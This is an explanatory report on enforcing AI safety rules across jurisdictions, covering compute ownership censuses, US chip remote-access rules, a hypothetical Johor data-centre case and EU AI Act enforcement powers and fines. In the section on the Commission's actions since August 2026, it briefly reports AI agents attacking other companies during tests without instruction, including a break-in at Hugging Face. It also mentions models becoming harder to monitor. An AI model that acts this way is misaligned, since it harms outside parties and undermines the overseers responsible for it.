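# Enforcing AI safety rules across jurisdictions that host compute or AI labs

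## Work out which government can compel which company

Enforcing AI safety rules across borders means getting a company to obey the rules of a government that has neither the company nor its computers in its territory. This situation is common because a company can have its head office in one country, train its models in a second and sell them in many more, and only a few countries are home to the companies that build the most advanced systems. Every other government has to work through whatever part of the business is in its territory, or through another government.

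An AI lab is a company that develops AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Labs train a model through a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers (weights), then run the finished model to answer users (inference). Both steps need compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres, which may hold tens of thousands of them. Data centres cost so much to build that many labs rent compute instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term compute provider for a company that supplies compute, excluding companies that only offer access to a ready-made model. A host jurisdiction is a country or state where a lab is based or where the data centres it uses are located. A lab can have several host jurisdictions, whose governments may want different things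 from it.

### Safety duties, chip controls and ordinary law

Safety duties apply to the developer of a model. They may require a lab to test for dangerous abilities before release, guard the weights against theft or report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act places such duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under export controls, which apply to goods and technology, a government requires a licence before certain chips go to certain places, users or uses. The official reviewing the application looks at who will end up with the computing power, but does not normally consider whether that user tests its models properly.

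General law also applies when an AI system causes harm, much as it would if a lorry or a medicine had caused it. This includes negligence, product liability, fraud, data protection and criminal law, none of which was written with AI in mind. For example, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer point out in *Global AI Governance* that the EU's data protection regulation is technology-neutral and covers AI whenever a system processes personal data.

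Safety duties and chip controls are separate, although political debate tends to conflate them. A lab can have a valid licence for every chip without ever having tested its model, or test carefully while training on smuggled chips. Tightening chip licences does not by itself make labs safer unless the government writes a safety condition into them.

### How far a state's power runs

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the power to make rules, the power to judge cases under them, and the power to enforce the rules and judgments by inspection, seizure or arrest. The third power, called enforcement jurisdiction, normally stops at the border. The classic statement of this limit is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, about a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish ship. The court held that states have wide freedom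 to apply their laws and their courts to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless a rule, such as a treaty, permits it. So a parliament in one country may lawfully set duties for a lab in another, but its inspectors may not enter the lab without the host government's consent.

A state can make rules for conduct abroad only if it has some link to that conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the links that matter for data centres, following the Restatement (Fourth), an American digest of foreign relations law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. Three governments can therefore have a good claim to regulate the same data centre: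 the country where it stands, the country where its operator has its headquarters, and the country whose residents' data it stores. The paper adds that a claim doesn't guarantee control, which depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with the other states involved.

The power to judge cases falls somewhere between the two. A court may hear a case against a foreign company that has enough connection with the place where the court sits, but if the company keeps no money there, the winner must ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. Courts often enforce foreign judgments for private debts but commonly refuse to enforce another state's fines.

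A government that wants something done abroad usually gives the order to a company it can reach at home. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement agencies obtain warrants for data that US companies hold, regardless of where the data centre is. American courts can make the company's own engineers retrieve the data because its offices, directors and bank accounts are within their reach. Other states may object, and *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) warns that such objections can make laws aimed at infrastructure abroad difficult to enforce. A company that receives conflicting orders from two governments will usually obey the one that can do it more harm.

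### Six points of control, from the chip to the user

Nvidia, an American company, leads the market in AI chip design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only producer of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The US government has made full use of its position by restricting exports. It can forbid a sale or allow it on conditions, and its rules extend to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Its control weakens once a chip has been delivered. Conditions may still bind the buyer, but to enforce them officials depend on records, tip-offs and the buyer's wish to keep buying.

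A country can send officials into the data centres on its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that every state has, however small. A host could demand an audit of the algorithms and data before training starts, or make operators register and describe their capacity and workloads, as Norway has done. But computation moves easily. The same researchers note that developers could usually send their training work to American sites without a significant loss of performance. A host with strict rules may therefore lose much of the computation it wanted to regulate.

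The company that owns or operates a data centre answers to its home government under the nationality principle. Heim and colleagues' proposal relies on this company because it sits between the regulator and the lab, so it can keep records, check what customers claim about their use of compute, and cut off those who break the rules. The research institute Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count covers chips from five makers and misses some owners, and Epoch AI warns that a company with its headquarters in one country may build its data centres elsewhere. Since all five companies are American, the US government has an opportunity to regulate data centres abroad through them, which host governments may see as a loss of control.

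The next company to consider is the tenant, the customer that rents the machines. It may be the lab itself, a subsidiary set up for the purpose, or a reseller. The tenant's home government can demand its accounts and contracts, and the government of its parent company can pressure the parent. Everyone else needs to find out who the tenant is, so many proposals depend on know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier investigates who its customer is, who owns it, and what it will do with the product.

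The state where a lab has its headquarters has the most power over it. The executives live there, much of the research staff works there, and a court there can order the company to produce documents, halt a release or pay. According to Hacker and colleagues, the companies that build the most advanced systems have their headquarters mainly in the United States, China, France and very few other states. A possible example of this power comes from *The Sovereignty Paradox*, in which the consultancy Axon Partners Group says a US export-control order forced the American lab Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. A consultancy's announcement of its own discussion paper is weak evidence for so large an event, but it is ordinary for a government to give orders to a company on its own territory. The headquarters state may be reluctant to use its power, because it also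 benefits from the company's taxes and jobs.

The last jurisdiction to consider is the market where the lab sells its model. The government there can make market access conditional on following its rules, fine the seller and forbid local businesses to use the product, all without any presence in the lab's country. But its leverage depends on how much the lab values the market, since the lab can choose to leave. If a lab has published its weights for anyone to download, there may be no sale to block.

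### Whether a data centre at home brings control

Many governments have hoped that attracting data centres would give them a say over AI, or at least free them from someone else's control. Researchers have used counts to test whether this works.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied the public cloud, meaning compute that any customer can rent on demand. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres around one location. They noted which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered AI chips, and China (27) and the United States (22) had almost half of them. Eight regions in the United States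 and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups by the chips they had. The Compute North, made up of China, the United States and 15 others, had chips suited to training. The Compute South, made up of another 13 countries, had only older chips, which were good enough to run a model. The rest, the Compute Desert, had none. A country in the North could in principle inspect a model before training. A country in the South could decide what runs locally but has little influence over what labs build, and a poor country in the Desert has few prospects of using compute to regulate AI.

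The census shows whether a region offers a type of chip but not how many, a large gap that the researchers acknowledge. A region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with thousands. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. Malaysia, for example, has a single region in the census, with the oldest chip on the list. Yet National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that in the same decade Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers may have moved some of those chips elsewhere, but many of the others went to data centres that a survey of six public clouds could miss.

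*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. It extends the same researchers' earlier census to nine providers with about 70% of the global market, adding three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips for training. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Most of the chips were Nvidia's.

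Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres that were both on their soil and owned by their own companies. The researchers say this result depends partly on their sample, which leaves out small local providers. The European countries might not have appeared either if the team had not looked specifically for European firms. The two censuses also can't be compared to measure growth. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with AI chips in 2023, but Brazil is the only South American country left in the later study, which suggests that the list of qualifying chips had changed. Still, the method is cheap and others can check it, and the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents it as a way for governments to track the compute they have.

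Richardson and colleagues studied who operates the data centres outside the United States. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries and checked each source by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator where they could find it, and used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

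| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country itself | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the money, because they run the big ones. The team used this to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government might reach. They took 54% as the share inside the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%.

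Richardson and colleagues themselves call that figure an initial estimate. Over a third of the value has no known operator, and the formula treats all of it as beyond American reach, which pushes the estimate down. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, which pushes it up. Some of the projects have not been built. The 54% comes from a Synergy Research Group count of hyperscale (very large) data centres, while the 775 projects include supercomputers and government clouds, so the calculation combines data on different kinds of facilities. The finding that the United States has far more reach over foreign data centres than any other government looks much more reliable than the figure itself.

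A government that hosts a data centre can inspect the building and shut it down. But the operator's home government can still compel the operator, and the data centre gives the host no leverage over a lab that can move its work elsewhere.

### The states where people use the models

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer think this view underrates countries without labs. They distinguish developer states, where companies build the large models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use those models. Nearly every country is a deployer state. Building a frontier model takes enormous resources, but adapting one takes about as much as ordinary software development, so they expect every country to have many small and medium-sized deployers rather than a few very large ones.

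They therefore argue that rules on deployers are easier to enforce. A local deployer has its staff and assets at home, so the regulator can punish it without foreign help. Many small firms have no common interest in lax enforcement, and a firm that follows the rules has good reason to complain about, or sue, a competitor that doesn't. The regulator also has a better chance of hiring people who understand the technology when it isn't bidding against a few very rich companies. Deployers also become the regulator's allies against the labs, since they want safer products from the labs and someone to share the liability.

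This forecast about market structure may be wrong. Labs sell their assistants directly to the public, and in those cases there is no local deployer to punish. Some dangers also arise before any deployment and involve no regulated local business, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model behaving dangerously during testing inside the lab.

Hacker and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the firms that deploy a general-purpose model cannot deal with all its risks, and that only a few states, which they call regulatory oligarchs, can enforce their rules abroad. They propose that the other states form coalitions. International standards bodies usually give each national member one vote and argue in technical terms, so small states can achieve more there than by passing a statute meant to apply worldwide that no one obeys. The AI Act then gives standards some force, because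 a provider that follows the recognised ones is presumed to comply with the Act. This approach is slow and depends on somebody with a large market making the standard matter. But for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a careless medical chatbot, their case for the deployer state seems right.

### A case in Johor

Suppose a developer with its parent company and most of its engineers in Shanghai rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A Singapore company operates the data centre. The developer trains a model there and sells access to users in the EU. The model is capable enough to fall under the AI Act's heaviest duties. Five governments have some power over the arrangement.

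| Government | Its hold | What it could do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The chips' design | Require a licence for the operator to go on serving this customer; deny the operator further chips | No inspection in Johor without Malaysia's consent; the licence concerns who uses the chips, and leaves the model's safety aside |
| Malaysia | The building, its machines and its electricity | Inspect, demand records or close the site, so far as Malaysian statutes give officials those powers | The developer can move its work and its weights to another country |
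| Singapore | The operator's registration, directors and accounts | Under suitable legislation, order the operator to identify its customer, produce records or end the contract | Singapore's own officers cannot enter the Johor site, and Malaysia may give the operator contrary orders |
| China | The parent company and the engineers | Order the parent to disclose, change or withdraw the model | No entry to the data centre, and little reason to enforce a European rule |
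| European Union | The market | Demand documents, fine the developer or, in the last resort, close the market to the model | No inspection in Johor or Shanghai; a fine is hard to collect if the developer keeps no assets in Europe |

The American position is the newest and the least settled. Until recently, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared free to rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts such rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance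 to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 comes to roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Johor contract, at about 32 million, is well over it.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips installed abroad before the rule can still need a new authorisation if their use changes. A data centre already serving such a customer has 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, also maintains that this kind of renting has been unlawful since 2023, a position that surprised much of the industry.

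It is debatable whether American law reaches this far. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A Singapore company that fought the rule in an American court could cite both facts. It might still prefer to drop the customer, because winning would not oblige Nvidia to sell it more chips.

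Suppose the European Commission wants to know whether the developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. The test results are in Shanghai. The operator has the logs that would show how long the training ran and on how many chips, but it sells nothing in Europe and has no duty to answer the Commission. The US government may hold some of the operator's customer records through its licensing process, but it collected them for another purpose and has no duty to share them. The Commission can ask Malaysia or Singapore for help. If both decline, it can question the developer, fine it if it doesn't answer, and eventually bar the model from the European market, perhaps without learning whether the model was dangerous.

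## Act against a foreign lab through access to the market

A government that cannot send inspectors into a foreign lab can still decide whether the lab may sell in the government's domestic market. The EU's AI Act uses this power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national regulators supervise most other AI systems. The rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until August 2, 2026.

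### Who has duties under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Shanghai developer in the Johor case becomes a provider under the Act when it sells access to its model in the EU, even though it trained the model in Malaysia and has no European office.

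The duties that Article 53 sets for all providers are mostly paperwork. Providers must write technical documentation and keep it ready for the authorities, tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Article 55 adds safety duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. According to the Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks,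 large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The 2,000 H100 chips in the Johor contract would pass that threshold after roughly five months of training. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The estimate assumes that the chips achieve 40% of that maximum, a plausible rate for a large training run, which gives a total of about 8 × 10^17 operations per second. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer must notify the Commission. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation, but the Commission may reject the argument.

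The computation threshold is a convenient first filter because a company can estimate its computation before training is finished. But a better method can produce an equally dangerous model with less computation, so the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on evaluations of their abilities, the number of users or the tools they can operate. The threshold also depends on developers reporting their computation honestly. The Commission does not measure it directly in data centres, and a developer that splits its training between several sites may be the only party that knows the total.

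Open-weight models can fall into the same class. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that publishing a model under an open licence can relieve its provider of some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so a lab may owe full duties for its newest model and have more time for an older one.

Most large labs have chosen to show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon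 Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties but must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before selling there, so that regulators have someone within reach. The representative is a person or firm inside the EU that answers to regulators on the provider's behalf. It checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy, and gives it to the AI Office on request. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need a representative only if the model has systemic risk.

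The representative gives the Commission a contact but few assets to seize, since fines for breaching the rules on models fall on the provider, and a representative can be a small firm with many clients. A provider that appoints no representative breaks the Act, but that breach alone doesn't give the Commission a way to enforce penalties against it.

### From a question to a ban

The Commission's formal powers start with requests for information under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. The Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can ask the Commission to send a request. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before a request is sent.

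EU law often allows a company to decline a simple request for information but requires it to answer a request made by formal decision. The AI Act makes this distinction in Article 75a, which covers AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company made both the system and the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not make this distinction and states that the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested".

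| | Request about a model | Simple request about a system | Request by decision about a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What can bring a fine? | No answer, or one that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading | An incorrect or misleading answer | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million |

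For requests by decision, Article 75c adds periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company responds. The first requests to model providers, in August 2026, were instead titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The wording of Article 91 suggests that recipients must still reply, and a legal briefing on Mondaq also treats these requests as binding. But no judge has yet ruled on the question, and a company fined for not replying would certainly argue in court that the title made a reply seem optional.

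Sources also differ on the size of the fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for model providers that refuse information or access. Article 101 sets a single ceiling of 3% or €15 million for every offence by a model provider. The lower figure comes from the rules on AI systems.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers to a request for information are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may bring in independent experts and demand access to the model through its API or by other means, including the source code.

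*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, allows access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission may also make the provider turn off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. This would be a strong safeguard against a lab preparing its model for the tests.

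Such an evaluation can take place from Brussels if the provider gives access to its systems. If the provider refuses, officials cannot go and get access themselves. For models, Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter a building. For AI systems, the AI Office has a power of inspection, but Article 75a limits it to premises in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider that withholds access, but the fine does not itself give the Commission access to the model.

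Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers its own commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure.

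In an emergency, the Commission can skip these stages. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on placing a model on the market. There must be an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power may be vulnerable in court. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and a lab facing a ban could argue that a power to block sales goes beyond that.

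The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act's duties, failed to answer a request properly, failed to carry out a corrective measure, or refused access for an evaluation. The Commission first sends its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, but only outside lawyers and experts can see its competitors' secrets.

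The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them, so an appeal carries some risk for the company. The Commission has five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine. Every request or other step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and litigation pauses it. A lab therefore cannot rely on a slow investigation to escape a fine.

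### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's briefing gives August 29, but the earlier date is more likely because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler is closer to the correspondence.

The requests required one group of companies to answer questions about safety and security, including how they protect their models, whether outside experts evaluate the models, and how they monitor them after release. The other group had to explain how they comply with copyright law and provide summaries of their training data. Mondaq adds that the second group had neither published full summaries nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks.

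The number of companies in each group is less clear. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the training-data group alone. But the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as giving about ten companies on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. The Swiss news site cash.ch, in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, gives "more than 30" as the total for all recipients. Virkkunen's numbers add up to about 30, so Mondaq has probably applied the total to one group.

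Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Both American labs had admitted that during tests their models attacked other companies without being instructed to. In the best-known case, which became public shortly before the Commission's powers began, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models.

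In November the Commission asked both labs further questions, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

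By early December 2026, the Commission's only publicly known use of these powers was to ask questions. It had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to withdraw a model. This is unsurprising after four months, since EU investigations of large technology companies usually take years, but it means nobody has yet seen how a foreign lab responds to these stronger measures.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers where these are not sufficient. It had held such talks with providers for a year before enforcement began. A good argument for this approach is that the labs know far more about their models than any regulator, and engineers may describe a weakness more openly when their lawyers aren't preparing for a fine. Virkkunen also points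 out that advanced models are increasingly difficult to evaluate, and evaluating them takes scarce expertise and time.

Critics worry that the talks will never end. In July 2026 researchers and campaign groups sent a letter asking Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to use the new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and to act before a major incident.

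In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent a second open letter, this one to the European Council, with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those on how much compute a lab used and how its model performed in tests.

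This second demand seems stronger. An early fine would show determination, but a fine based on poor evidence could fail in court and make the next one harder. Independent checks would help whether the Commission prefers to talk or punish, because it needs to know when a company's answers are wrong. The AI Office already has the power to run these checks under Article 92. It could begin with one of the labs whose models have caused incidents, without accusing the lab of breaking the law.

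Staffing may be the tighter limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even with these posts, the Office would have to choose carefully which models to examine. It also faces political pressure, since President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies.

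### How much a fine deters

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. According to a calculation in Lawfare, Google's parent, Alphabet, could be fined more than €9 billion. The EU's data protection and online platform laws allow higher percentages.

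A company deciding whether to obey will also consider how likely the fine is. A simple estimate of the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance that the Commission imposes it.

| Chance of the highest fine | Expected cost, turnover €20 billion | Expected cost, turnover €200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €600 million | €15 million |
| 50% | €300 million | €7.5 million |
| 10% | €60 million | €1.5 million |
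| 2% | €12 million | €0.3 million |

Suppose proper safety testing would delay a release and cost the larger lab €50 million. If the lab cared only about money, it would test when the chance of the highest fine was above one in twelve. If testing cost the smaller lab €5 million, the chance would have to be above one in three. The smaller lab faces a heavier fine for its size, but is harder to deter in this example because the cost of testing doesn't fall in proportion to turnover.

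The chance of collecting the fine matters just as much. If the Commission could collect only half the time, the larger lab would need to expect a one-in-six chance of being fined, and the smaller lab a two-in-three chance. If the Commission could never collect, no fine would be large enough.

These examples assume the maximum fine. Actual fines must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and the Commission takes account of commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. But companies also fear bad publicity, lawsuits and losing customers who need a supplier that follows the law.

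The calculation gives some support to Touzet's argument for acting early. Labs have no past cases from which to estimate their chance of being fined, so the first decisions will shape their estimates. Raising that chance from 2% to 10% would deter labs as much as multiplying the maximum fine by five, and would not require a new law.

If the larger lab made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a year's exclusion from that market would cost it €4 billion in turnover, more than six times the highest fine. But European businesses and public bodies that depended on its models would suffer as well, and the lab would know this. The Commission will find it much easier to threaten a provider that has few European customers or whose models have good European substitutes.

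### Where the market gives no hold

Market access gives regulators the most leverage over companies that want to stay in the market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese lab DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected the answer and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week.

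The case arose under data protection law, before the AI Act's duties on models applied, but a safety regulator could meet the same response. A company can keep denying that a law covers it, even when it does, as long as it has no staff or money within the regulator's reach. The regulator then has the most leverage over app stores, payment companies and cloud providers, which usually have offices in Europe and can make a service harder to find or buy. But Article 93 addresses only the model's provider, so European authorities would have to use other laws to act against these intermediaries.

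Removing an app from stores also stops new downloads but leaves the copies already on people's phones. The Garante's order gave Italians some protection from a service whose operator would not answer the regulator's questions, but it did not produce the answers. A safety regulator that blocked a service because its developer withheld test results would still not have those results.

The Commission can fine a foreign lab but may be unable to collect the money. Inside the EU, national authorities can enforce a Commission fine much like a court judgment, against bank accounts, property or money that customers owe. The big American labs have European subsidiaries and large European sales, so they have good reason to pay. A lab that sells from abroad and keeps its money there can refuse to pay, since courts there are unlikely to enforce the fine. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission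 has five years to collect after its decision becomes final, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts the period, but the extra time helps only if the lab acquires assets in Europe worth seizing.

The provider of an open-weight model may be willing to cooperate with a recall but unable to carry it out. Once a lab has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them on their own machines and pass them on. The Commission can fine the lab and make it take down its own copy, but it cannot recall the copies on thousands of private computers. It would have to act before publication, when it would rely heavily on tests that the provider carries out itself.

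In some cases, regulators can still hold a local company responsible. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a lab's licence clearly excludes Europe and a European business builds the model into a product anyway, the business counts as the model's provider. It has assets in the EU and can be held accountable, though it may lack both the training records and the expertise to assess a model it didn't build. The rule also doesn't cover a criminal who uses the weights at home.

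The hardest case is a model that a lab uses only internally. The Act's duties begin when a lab places a model on the EU market, and a lab that keeps its most capable model for its own research has not done so. Such a model can still write software, run experiments and, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, attack outsiders during a test. If it attacked a European hospital from a data centre in Texas, the harm would occur in Europe even though the lab had never offered the model for sale there.

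The Commission has some power to act before a model is released. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before they come out. This is plausible for a model a lab is preparing to sell in Europe. For a model the lab never intends to sell, the Commission would have to rely on the lab's other products. It could ask about the internal model to judge whether the company runs its business safely, as it partly does in its November questions about incidents. A lab with large European sales would probably answer at least some of these questions, but it could refuse the rest by arguing that the Act doesn't cover the model. The Commission would then have to defend its broader reading in court.

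## Get a host government to fund its regulator under shared law

One government normally cannot make another hire or pay for inspectors. The EU is an exception because its member states have accepted shared laws and a shared court. If a member state hosts a lab's European business but fails to set up the regulator that EU law requires, the European Commission can sue the state, and the Court of Justice can eventually fine it.

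No other kind of host faces such strong compulsion. It applies to Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have the subsidiaries that deal with their European customers, but not to the United States, where both companies have their headquarters.

### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI products, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks the AI systems on the state's market. States had to name both by August 2, 2025, according to *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm RPC. Each state must also choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the Commission, other states and the public.

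The article also requires states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. States must review these needs every year. Every two years, starting in August 2025, they must report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, including whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where member states can discuss them and make recommendations.

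Article 70 sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and each state assesses itself, so proving that a regulator has too little money to do its job is much harder than proving that a state has no regulator. The reports should help a little, because when a government calls its funding adequate, others can compare that claim with the regulator's vacancies and backlog.

Many states missed the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported in mid-September that the Commission's public list showed a single point of contact for only seven of the 27 member states: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Ireland was also among the first six states to designate the authorities that enforce the Act, according to the law firm Matheson in *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight*.

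### How the Commission takes a state to court

The EU treaties set out the procedure for suing a member state, known as an infringement proceeding. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, which describes the suspected breach and asks for a reply, usually within two months. If the reply doesn't satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion with a deadline to comply. It can then refer the case to the Court of Justice.

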